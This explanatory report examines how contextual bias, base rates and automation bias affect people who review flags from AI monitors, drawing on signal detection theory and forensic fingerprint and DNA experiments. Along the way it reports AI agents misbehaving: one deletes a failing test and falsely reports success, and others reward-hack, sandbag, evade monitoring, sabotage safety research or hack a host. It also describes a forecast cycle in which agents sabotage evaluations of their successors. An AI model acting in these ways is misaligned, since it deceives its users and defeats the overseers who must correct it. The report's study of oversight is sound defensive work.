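# Contextual bias in human review of flags from AI monitoring systems

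## How a flag becomes a human verdict

AI agents are programs based on language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code. The companies that build them cannot read everything they do, so they rely on monitors. A monitor is an automated system, usually a language model itself, that reads the transcript of an agent's work and flags possible misbehaviour. The transcript contains the agent's instructions, its actions, the results its tools returned and, where available, its written reasoning. A flag often includes a score, a category and a written reason. A small share of flags goes to a reviewer, a person who examines the transcript and records a verdict.

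Reviewers usually know things that are not in the transcript. They may know which model ran, the monitor's assessment, what a colleague thinks, and how a bad finding would hurt the company. Any of this could lead them to over-read a flag, judging a harmless or accidental anomaly to be intentional misbehaviour, or to explain it away, judging real misbehaviour to be a harmless error, a misunderstanding or a product of the test. As of late November 2026, nobody had published a test of how prone these reviewers are to either mistake. The available evidence comes from experiments on forensic examiners, studies of people who check other kinds of machine alert, and AI incidents whose meaning people have examined or disputed.

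### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the public figures on how much of this work people still do. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in two thousand. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that one to two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so a person reads roughly one transcript in every one or two million.

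OpenAI's figures are similar. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's voluntary reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs were escalated for review. IT Brief UK, covering the same disclosure, reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. Two internal teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents, handled the escalated cases. OpenAI's own staff triggered many of the 1,000 alerts by deliberately provoking the system.

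At Anthropic, at least two more automated steps come between the monitor and the person. Software filters the flags, and language models summarise what remains. Anthropic calls this "recursive summarization", which normally means condensing long material in stages, with each summary feeding the next. A person opens a case only after these steps, almost always within a week of the run and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

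Some reviewers have much less time. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. They infer from public documents that companies expect a reviewer facing a live alert either to dismiss it quickly as a false alarm or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. A reviewer with half an hour presumably relies more on the summary than one with several days, though nobody has measured this. They also give the example of a burst of 5,000 flags, which would take a hundred weeks to clear at 50 readings a week, although they allow that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

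Because of this sorting, the 50 transcripts the reviewer sees are a poor guide to what agents do in general and to the other 99,950 flags. The base rate is the share of flags that are genuine misbehaviour. It may be much higher after filtering than before, depending on how good the filter is, but the reviewer cannot tell from the caseload alone. Pistillo and colleagues do not report, for either company, how many human-reviewed cases turned out to be genuine. Planted cases also affect the reviewer's judgement, since someone who has learned that many alerts are colleagues' tests has an innocent explanation ready for the next one.

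Reviewers may also see a category, a reason and a summary, all written by models, before they read the transcript itself. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and METR's staff delegated much of the reading to AI. They later warned that one of the models they used would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript", and that their own impressions were probably coloured by the biases of their AI analysts. These are the investigators' observations about their own work, and they gave no rate for the problem. But a summary written from the agent's point of view can explain away the agent's behaviour before any human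 reads the transcript.

### Four questions inside one verdict

A verdict such as "misaligned" or "benign" combines several judgments, which an example can help separate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent assigned to update integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one test and deleted it. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it told the user, with a green tick, that the integration tests were converted.

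What happened here? The agent deleted a test and reported success. A reviewer can settle that from the record.

Whether the deletion was permitted depends on the instructions. If the user had said that obsolete tests could be deleted, the deletion might be fine and the only problem would be the report.

The agent may have meant to mislead, summarised carelessly, or treated the test as no longer part of the job. The transcript provides some evidence about which explanation is right, but not always enough to decide.

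The last question is what the company should do. It might restore the test, tell the user, look for the same pattern elsewhere or hold back a release. Facts about stakes and deadlines should inform this decision, but not the answers to the other three questions.

The division is analytical and does not come from any developer's published procedure. Some evidence suggests, however, that people find some of these questions harder than others. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents, looking for episodes in which the developer had to correct the agent or push back. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the episodes. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the problem had been resolved, 79% on what form it took, and 65% on its cause. Language models labelling the same material also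 did worst on cause and on severity of damage, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in the judgments themselves.

These are raw percentages from a small sample, the labellers worked from extracted records, and the episodes were mostly everyday friction, not suspected sabotage. Still, as one would expect, agreement is highest on what the log shows and lowest on why the agent did it, which is the question a finding of intent depends on.

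### What counts as contextual bias

Contextual bias is a change in judgment caused by information that is irrelevant to the question being judged. Suppose a reviewer learns, just before opening the deleted-test transcript, that the model is due for release on Friday and that a confirmed case of deception would delay it. She decides that the agent's report was careless, but she would have called it deceptive if she had not known about the release. The release date cannot have influenced why the agent wrote the report as it did, so it should not have influenced her decision.

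The same date is relevant to what the company should do and how fast. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question, so "task-relevant information" means the information a reviewer needs to answer the specific question asked. A reviewer who answers all four questions at once has no reliable way to use the release date in one answer without letting it influence the others.

Disagreement between reviewers is not enough to show bias. Two reviewers with different background knowledge who reach different verdicts might have disagreed even with the same knowledge. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers used the same codebook and records but still gave different cause labels about a third of the time. Such random inconsistency has no particular direction, whereas bias makes verdicts lean one way more strongly when reviewers have a certain piece of information than when they lack it.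 That pattern only shows across many cases, so a single disputed flag cannot show whether bias or inconsistency caused the disagreement.

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output, including failure to look where the machine raised no alarm. Giving a monitor's score the weight that its past accuracy justifies is good reasoning, not automation bias. Automation bias is narrower than contextual bias because it requires a machine, and the release-date example doesn't involve one. It is also broader because it can occur without irrelevant information, as when a reviewer never opens certain transcripts because the monitor didn't flag them. The two overlap when a monitor's written reason sways a reviewer more than the monitor's track record justifies. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions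 to favour. That figure needs to be compared with how often people would have chosen the option unaided, and the trial concerned decisions about research, not flags.

Giving reviewers too little context can also lead to errors. *BenchShield* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing the task properly), includes a small test of this. A language model received the task description, the agent's transcript and the final outcome, but no logs from the host machine or record of how the score came about, and had to judge whether the agent had cheated. On a majority vote over three trials, the model missed 65% of the real exploits and judged 62.5% of the honest runs to be cheating. Its accuracy on a single trial averaged 36.4%, worse than chance.

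The judge was a model and the sample came from only 26 tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a person would do. The reason for the failure is more likely to apply to people. According to *BenchShield*, the transcript shows what the agent attempted, but a reviewer needs the grader's source code to know which attempts could have affected the score, and the outcome record to know whether one did. A person without those documents would lack the same facts. Withholding them to keep the reviewer impartial would leave the reviewer guessing, and irrelevant information can sway a judgment most when the reviewer is guessing.

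### How often automated flags are wrong

No one has published an error rate for the flags in Anthropic's or OpenAI's review queues. The closest substitutes are tests on transcripts with known labels and one large research pipeline's check of its own output.

METR (2025) released the main labelled collection, which contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on software and research problems. METR's best monitors scored 0.96 on it for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. These scores are the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hall and Thompson reran the test in October 2026 with newer models added. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless runs, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Higher catch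 rates came with more false alarms. Researchers had created most of the sandbagging cases artificially, by telling a model to sabotage the task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning.

A monitor that flags only 5% of harmless runs can still give reviewers more false alarms than real catches. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item evidently about Hall and Thompson's study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means 60% of flags were wrong. That share depends on how common misbehaviour is in the traffic, so it does not transfer to any particular company's queue. Zhang found severe overselling of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. When genuine cases are that rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

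The false-alarm counts in these tests also depend on whether the runs labeled harmless really are. People had checked 1,014 of the harmless runs in METR's collection. Another 8,229 were presumed harmless without anyone reading them, and METR expects 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. A test that relies on these labels would count a correct flag on a mislabeled run as a false alarm.

In the research pipeline, built by Tang and colleagues, a language model went through the sessions and extracted 29,896 apparent episodes of misalignment, each with quotations as evidence. The same model then judged, with no new information, whether the evidence supported each claim, and kept 16,118 (53.9%). The rejections are not human verdicts, but two experts who read 200 of the surviving records judged 93% of them genuine. The first pass looked for friction with users, which is a looser criterion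 than the misbehaviour safety monitors look for, so the 53.9% is not a reliable estimate of a monitor's precision.

Tang and colleagues also read 100 of the unfiltered records by hand and found two recurring mistakes, which are more useful to know about than the percentage. The first concerned what was permitted. The model flagged departures from its own idea of proper conduct although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. The second concerned what had happened. The model blamed the agent for something that could not be determined from the log, because the relevant files or tool results were missing. Both mistakes push towards over-reading. A human reviewer could make either one unaided, but a reviewer who starts from a flag's written reason may also adopt the model's mistake.

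### The untested step

Developers evaluate their automated monitors, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on such evaluations. However, Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", which come after the monitor. Anthropic may have run smaller checks but has published no results from any. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

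Apollo Research, the safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review the flags. Apollo has some stake in this claim because it does this kind of testing, but the developers' own statements support it.

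They propose seeding agent activity with known flaws and counting how many get past both the monitor and the reviewer, much as American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. This would be a real improvement on having no data, but it would measure only half of the problem. A miss rate includes misbehaviour that reviewers explain away but not innocent conduct that they read too much into, so a reviewer who called every flag sabotage would get a perfect score.

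## The two errors and what each costs

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, so measuring her accuracy requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of genuine cases that she calls genuine. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that she calls genuine. Explaining away lowers her hit rate, and over-reading raises her false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists devised to study the limits of the senses, explains why the two rates tend to rise and fall together. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) illustrates the theory with a phone set to vibrate. Someone expecting an important call checks it at the faintest buzz and often finds that nobody rang, while someone who dislikes interruptions waits for an unmistakable buzz and misses some calls. Both may be equally good at telling the phone's vibration from that of a passing lorry, but they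 differ in how much evidence they want before they check.

### One queue, three reviewers

We can model each transcript as leaving a reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Genuine misbehaviour leaves more on average than harmless conduct, but the two ranges overlap because an honest agent's mistake can look sinister and a dishonest agent's log can look harmless. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two ranges are for a particular reviewer. Her criterion is the amount of suspicion at which she starts judging cases to be genuine misbehaviour.

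In the simplest version of the theory, both ranges are bell curves of equal width, and

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 10% gives −1.28. A reviewer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. A reviewer who guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

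Suppose this reviewer has an invented queue of 1,000 flags, of which 50 are genuine. She calls 40 of the 50 genuine, but also 95 of the 950 harmless cases. Only about 30% of her positive verdicts are right, although she is good at the job. The table compares her with two colleagues who have the same d′ but a different criterion.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | Harmless cases called genuine | Positive verdicts that are right |
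|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 10% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 20% | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |
| Charitable | 53% | 2% | 26 | 24 | 19 | 58% |

The suspicious reviewer catches five more real cases than the balanced one but also mistakes 95 more innocent runs for misbehaviour. The charitable reviewer's findings of misbehaviour are the most likely to be correct, but she misses almost half the real cases. All three are equally good at telling misbehaviour from innocent runs.

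The criterion is usually calculated as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], the formula given in the neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to say yes. The balanced reviewer's c is 0.22, the suspicious reviewer's −0.22 and the charitable reviewer's 0.99.

Accuracy alone would hide all of this. The balanced reviewer gives the right verdict on 895 of the 1,000 flags, but a person who dismissed every flag unread would be right on 950. Fingerprint researchers face the same problem. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (2024) gives the example of a test in which 90% of the pairs match. A novice who answers "same" every time scores 90% and can outscore a competent but cautious examiner.

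A d′ of 2.12 is probably too high for the hardest cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one human researcher, standing in for a future misaligned model, ran ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, knowing that half the records they might receive were sabotaged. They had 90 minutes per record, could use AI assistants and run their own experiments, and estimated the probability that each record was sabotaged.

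If every probability above 54% counts as an accusation, the auditors had a hit rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. With the cut-off at 30%, those rates were 82% and 73%. By the formula above, d′ was only about 0.5 at the first cut-off and 0.3 at the second. Lowering the cut-off produced more hits almost entirely by accepting more false alarms. On the ranking measure that METR used for its monitors, where 0.5 is guessing, the auditors scored 0.59, with a margin of error that includes 0.5. The invented balanced reviewer would score about 0.93.

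Applying the 51% and 31% rates to the 1,000-flag queue gives about 26 real cases among some 320 accusations, so only 8% of the accusations are right. In a similar calculation that assumes 1% of records are sabotaged, Shenoy and colleagues find that about 1.6% of the flagged audits would be real sabotage. However, their auditors were not reviewing a monitor's flags, and their saboteur was an expert trying to avoid detection. A deleted test with a false success report should be much easier to catch than a subtly bad experimental design.

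### How context moves the criterion

Knowing that a finding of deception would delay Friday's release can make a reviewer want more proof, but it cannot reduce the overlap between the two ranges of suspicion. If the balanced reviewer starts to require as much proof as the charitable reviewer in the table, she makes 76 fewer false accusations and misses 14 more real cases. A rumour that the same model had deceived a user last month could lead her to accept less proof.

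Useful information, by contrast, can raise a reviewer's hit rate while lowering her false-alarm rate. With the grader's source code and the outcome record, for example, she can clear some innocent runs and convict some guilty ones. *BenchShield* attributes its judge's poor performance to the absence of these documents. Researchers can tell the two effects apart if they have cases with known answers. When a piece of context raises or lowers both rates together and leaves d′ unchanged, it has moved the criterion.

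However, we cannot tell from the numbers how context affected the reviewer's judgment. She may have lowered her standard of proof, or she may have kept it and found every ambiguous line a little more incriminating. If the second effect is equally strong for genuine and harmless transcripts, the two produce the same hits and false alarms. Context can also reduce sensitivity, for instance if a reviewer feels so sure of the answer that she stops reading.

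### A fair prior and a score counted twice

The rumour about last month's deception is a more awkward case than the release date, because it might have some bearing on the truth. A model that deceived one user may be likelier to deceive another. Reviewers are entitled to expectations, and a reviewer who knows that most flags are harmless would be foolish to forget it. Bayes' rule gives a way to separate an expectation of this kind from bias:

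odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the transcript would be if the agent had misbehaved as if it had not. In the invented queue, 50 flags are genuine and 950 are harmless, so the odds before reading are 1 to 19. If a transcript is four times as likely under misbehaviour, the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of 4 in 23, or 17%. A reviewer who ignored the base rate and went by the transcript alone would put the probability at 80%.

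A reviewer can overestimate the chance of misbehaviour by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of misbehaviour in these runs were 1 to 57 before the monitor looked at them, and the monitor's high score tripled them to 1 to 19. Without seeing the score, the reviewer would judge the transcript four times as likely under misbehaviour, which would raise the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. If the score influences her reading and she judges the transcript twelve times as likely instead, she has counted the monitor's factor of three a second time. The odds become 12 to 19, a probability of 39%. A company that acts on any case with at least a 25% chance of being genuine would act on this one, when it should have left it alone.

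Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, follows the US National Commission on Forensic Science in setting out a test for which facts an examiner should use. Context is task-relevant if it changes p(E|H) or p(E|A), the probability of seeing the evidence (E) under the incriminating explanation (H) or the innocent one (A). Otherwise it is task-irrelevant, even if it makes H more or less probable overall. When comparing fingerprints, an examiner should therefore consider whether a print came from a curved surface, which affects how it looks, but not whether the suspect confessed, which does not change the ridges.

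When the test is applied to a flag, the reviewer is told about the user's permission to delete obsolete tests but not about the release date. The reviewer is also told only some of the model's history. A general reputation for dishonesty is left out because it changes only the prior. But if the model is known to print a green tick at the end of nearly every task, finished or not, the reviewer needs to know that, because it makes a false green tick more likely under the innocent explanation.

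Information that would make a reviewer right more often may still be worth withholding, because people who rely on her verdict may count that information twice. Thompson and others call this problem the criminalist's paradox. A fingerprint examiner who hears about a confession may well reach more correct conclusions. But the jury also hears the confession, and if it treats the fingerprint identification as separate confirmation, it counts the confession twice. A safety team would make the same mistake if it treated the monitor's score and a reviewer's verdict as independent signs of guilt when the reviewer had relied on the score.

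### What a small shift does to a verdict

Thompson also calculated how quickly an identification loses evidential value as the threshold for declaring one drops. He fitted a signal detection model to data from a large accuracy study of fingerprint examiners. In the model, examiners declared an identification when the similarity between two prints was at least 2.97 standard deviations above the average for prints from different sources. At that threshold, an identification was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same source as for prints from different sources. That ratio fell to about 250 at a threshold of 2.75 and to 38.7 at a threshold of 2.

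The fall is steep because examiners already identify most of the true matches, so a lower threshold can add only so many more, while false identifications start close to zero and multiply. Thompson's result holds for any two overlapping bell curves with the criterion in the overlap, and the invented reviewers follow the same pattern. A positive verdict from the charitable reviewer multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 26 (53% divided by 2%), one from the balanced reviewer by 8, and one from the suspicious reviewer by 4.5. All three would record the same verdict, and Albright points out that someone who receives a single verdict may have no way to know whether a strict or a loose criterion produced it.

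Fingerprint examiners also have a second threshold, below which they exclude a match, and they call anything in between inconclusive. Albright objects that this lets them avoid deciding difficult comparisons, which makes their error rate look lower because the cases most likely to produce errors aren't counted. A flag reviewer who may answer "undetermined" could make her own error rate look lower in the same way. Forcing her to guess when the log lacks the decisive file would be worse, so it is better to count the undetermined cases and report them alongside the errors.

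Thompson then placed his examiners in a simple hypothetical court, where the verdict depends on an eyewitness and a fingerprint. Going from the strictest thresholds to the loosest raised the share of guilty suspects convicted from 53% to 76%, and the share of innocent suspects convicted from 0.6% to 8.1%.

Some forensic researchers have argued that irrelevant context may still promote accurate decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents Thompson's analysis as the kind of work that can overcome such "errant forensic logic", but Thompson's own figures do not refute that argument so completely. He gave the court one point for each correct outcome, and subtracted one for each guilty person acquitted and ten for each innocent person convicted. When only 10% of suspects were guilty, the strictest thresholds scored best, with 85 against 15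 for the loosest. When 90% were guilty, the loosest thresholds scored best, with 49 against 15 for the strictest, even though loosening the threshold always made an identification weaker evidence.

The objections to letting examiners adjust the threshold case by case are mostly practical. Thompson notes that examiners learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be partial or slanted, so they can't easily judge how strong the case is. A reviewer who learns about a run from the team that wants to ship the model has the same problem. If examiners shift their thresholds anyway, Thompson wants them at least to disclose it.

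### Rare cases and missed cases

Even a reviewer who is told nothing about an individual case forms an expectation from the cases they have already seen. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to it, and that drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare.

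Fingerprint comparison is somewhat closer to reading a flag, because the person has the evidence in front of her and must decide what it means. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge 100 pairs of prints each, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were matches. People missed more matches when matches were rare and made more false matches when matches were common. Most of the change was in the criterion and little was in d′. The effect appeared only among participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right.

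Growns, Dunn and colleagues repeated the experiment with forensic science students and untrained people, this time giving everyone feedback (*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, 2022). When 90% of the pairs matched instead of 50%, participants wrongly declared a match on 70% of the non-matching pairs, up from 45%, and missed 13% of the matching pairs, down from 29%. Prevalence had no detectable effect on sensitivity. The students were slightly more sensitive than the untrained group but shifted their criterion just as much. Making participants compare the prints region by region did not help either.

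Part of this shift is sensible, because by Bayes' rule a person who knows that matches are rare should want stronger evidence before declaring one. The habit becomes dangerous when a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a bomb, or when the base rate changes but the person's expectation does not. Flag reviewers are exposed to the second problem because the base rate in their queue depends on the filter. If a developer improved its filter, the share of genuine cases in the queue might rise from 5% to 30%, and a reviewer who had spent months dismissing false alarms could keep dismissing flags as readily as before.

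The reviewer may not adapt without feedback, which was necessary for the effect in the 2021 experiment. She seldom learns for certain whether an agent that behaved ambiguously meant to deceive, though she may learn that an alert was a colleague's test.

Researchers disagree about how easily people can avoid these misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people searching for rare targets had simply sped up, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Growns and colleagues reviewed later work and write that letting people correct their answers, forcing them to slow down and warning them explicitly have largely failed. If haste is the cause, a second look at dismissed flags should catch some misses. It would help less if the reviewer had read carefully but required more evidence than the case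 contained.

### Weighing the errors

The immediate effect of over-reading is lost time. The suspicious reviewer makes 95 more false accusations than the balanced one and catches five more real cases. If each false accusation took someone the 90 minutes that Shenoy and colleagues allowed per audit, the company would spend about 140 more hours, or 28 hours for each additional real case.

Retraining a model on a wrong verdict could do more harm. A developer that mistakes a careless summary for a lie may train the model against lying. That would leave the carelessness in place and might disturb behaviour that was fine. False accusations also reduce trust. Four in five of the suspicious reviewer's positive verdicts are wrong, and the engineers who receive them will notice. They may start to demand more evidence before they respond, so a period of over-reading can lead to a period of explaining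 away.

When a reviewer explains away a real case, the agent carries on and nobody fixes anything. If the agent deletes awkward tests, somebody may lose an afternoon to debugging. The harm could be far greater in the "misalignment cycle" that Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which a misaligned agent working on AI research influences its successor's training or sabotages the evaluations that would have exposed the successor's faults. Each generation could then pass its misalignment to the next. This is a forecast, and nobody has observed a full cycle, but missing a single case at the start of one would do more harm than thousands of wasted audits.

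A hit is also less useful when the reviewer cannot say what went wrong. Auditors in the sabotage experiment had 155 opportunities to identify a particular piece of sabotage. They fully identified it in 17% and missed it altogether in 74%. Shenoy and colleagues add that auditors often gave the correct diagnosis a low probability and listed wrong ones alongside it, which would leave a safety team unsure what to fix.

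Because the costs differ so much between cases, no single criterion can suit them all. The next table applies three invented sets of costs to the same three reviewers, counting each false alarm as one unit and each miss as 1, 10 or 50 units.

| Cost of one miss | Balanced | Suspicious | Charitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 195 | **43** |
| 10 | **195** | 240 | 259 |
| 50 | 595 | **440** | 1,219 |

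In each row, a different reviewer does the least damage. The charitable reviewer does the least when a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and by far the most when a miss is fifty times as bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, acting on a case does less expected damage than dismissing it whenever the probability that the case is genuine exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when the errors are equally bad, 9% when a miss is ten times as bad, and 2% when it is fifty times as bad.

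Thompson's court weighted the errors the other way, treating a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal, so his case for strict thresholds does not apply to flags about severe harm. A false alarm about an agent usually leads to more checking, which is reversible, while retraining is harder to undo. A 17% chance that the transcript is genuine might therefore justify pausing the agent and reading further, but not changing the model.

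To keep the consequences of an error from influencing the judgment of what the agent did or meant, the reviewer can report how strongly the evidence points to misbehaviour, and the developer can set the cut-offs for action in advance, one for each level of severity. Many European forensic examiners work in a similar way, reporting a likelihood ratio, or a phrase tied to one, and leaving the conclusion to the court. Thompson thinks this plausibly reduces bias, because the examiner no longer has a threshold to shift. But he warns that an examiner who hears about an eyewitness might report a higher ratio, and he advises laboratories to restrict what examiners know, however they report their findings.

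## What experiments on forensic examiners found

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag in a van linked to the attack. The FBI ran the print through its database and matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed on the match, but Spanish police traced the print to another man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free after 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised to him and his family, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

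The case made contextual bias in forensic science a public issue, although bias only partly explains the error. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* lists the unusual similarity of the two men's prints first among the causes. As many as ten details on Mayfield's finger matched details on Daoud's in relative position. The examiners then began to reason backwards, from Mayfield's prints to the crime-scene print. They charted 15 details that the two supposedly shared, but Daoud's finger lacked five of them. The crime-scene print was blurred or ambiguous in those five places, and the inspector general found no evidence that the first examiner had noticed any of the five details before he saw Mayfield's prints.

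Knowledge of Mayfield's background seems to have contributed more to the laboratory's failure to correct its mistake than to the mistake itself. The laboratory did not know that he was Muslim when it made the identification, although some people suspected that his religion had influenced the match. By the time the Spanish police disputed the match in April, the examiners had learned his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. One unit chief admitted that if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically and caught the error. The inspector general concluded that what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably helped to stop them from reconsidering, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own experts.

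A panel of outside experts put more weight on expectation and on the pressure of a terrorism investigation. The inspector general doubted that pressure was to blame, because the same examiner had searched seven other prints from the case under the same pressure without declaring a match. The case can't be rerun without that pressure to test which view is right.

### Fingerprints judged twice

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, found a way to rerun other cases with the context changed. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain examiners would stand by their earlier matches and urged Dror not to waste his time. Charlton still became a co-author of the study.

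Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners agreed to be tested without their knowledge at some point in the next year. A colleague later gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed all five matches. The examiners could take as long as they wanted and were told to ignore the story. Three of them now called the pair a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one again called it a match.

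The experiment had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the five would have changed their minds anyway. In a later retest with no story attached, fingerprint examiners repeated about 89% of their earlier identifications. If each of the five had an 11% chance of changing, four or more would change in about one in 1,500 experiments. If these prints were hard enough to raise that chance to 30%, it would still happen in only about 3% of experiments. The story therefore probably had an effect, but five people are too few to show how large it was. The story was also unusually strong, because it practically gave the examiners the answer. A flag reviewer would be in the same position if a colleague handed her a transcript and said it was last month's notorious false alarm.

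Dror and Charlton used more ordinary background information in a second experiment, also published in 2006. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four that they had called matches and four non-matches. Half of the pairs came with no background information. The others came with a detail that suggested the earlier verdict was wrong, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

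*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. That figure covers only the 24 pairs that came with a story, on which the examiners changed four judgments. They also changed two judgments, or 8%, on the 24 pairs that came without one. If the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 pairs, at least four would have landed on pairs with a story a third of the time, so these numbers alone cannot separate the effect of the story from ordinary inconsistency.

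The 17% also hides the direction of the changes.

| Earlier verdict | Background given | Pairs | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suggests a non-match | 12 | 4 |
| Non-match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Non-match | Suggests a match | 12 | 0 |

Information that pointed to innocence led examiners to withdraw four matches, but information that pointed to guilt produced no new ones. The only change from non-match to match was on a pair presented without any such information, by an examiner who made half of all the changes. Examiners need more evidence to declare a match than to rule one out, so context may more easily lead them to withdraw a match than to declare one. If flag reviewers are similar, irrelevant context would more readily lead them to excuse real misbehaviour than to see misbehaviour in harmless conduct. But twelve pairs per row are too few to rely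 on, and other experiments have found that context can also push people towards guilt. In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues cite work by Kukucka and Kassin in which knowing about a confession influenced handwriting comparisons.

### One DNA mixture, seventeen new analysts

A sample that mixes several people's DNA leaves room for interpretation, even though DNA has a reputation for being more objective than fingerprints. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used data from such a sample in a Georgia gang rape case. One of the attackers had named other suspects in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required corroboration before prosecutors could use his testimony. The analysts on the case concluded that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor to the mixture. Dror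 and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

This is good evidence that experts disagree, since all 17 worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines and still gave three different answers. It is much weaker evidence of bias, because Dror and Hampikian did not randomly assign which analysts learned about the plea bargain. They compared the 17 with the analysts who had handled the original case, who may have differed in other ways or been among the few who would have reached that conclusion anyway. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. They also describe tests in which laboratories given identical mixture data calculated how rare a matching profile would be, with answers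 ranging from one in 434,600 to less than one in a quadrillion.

### Breadth, and experiments that found nothing

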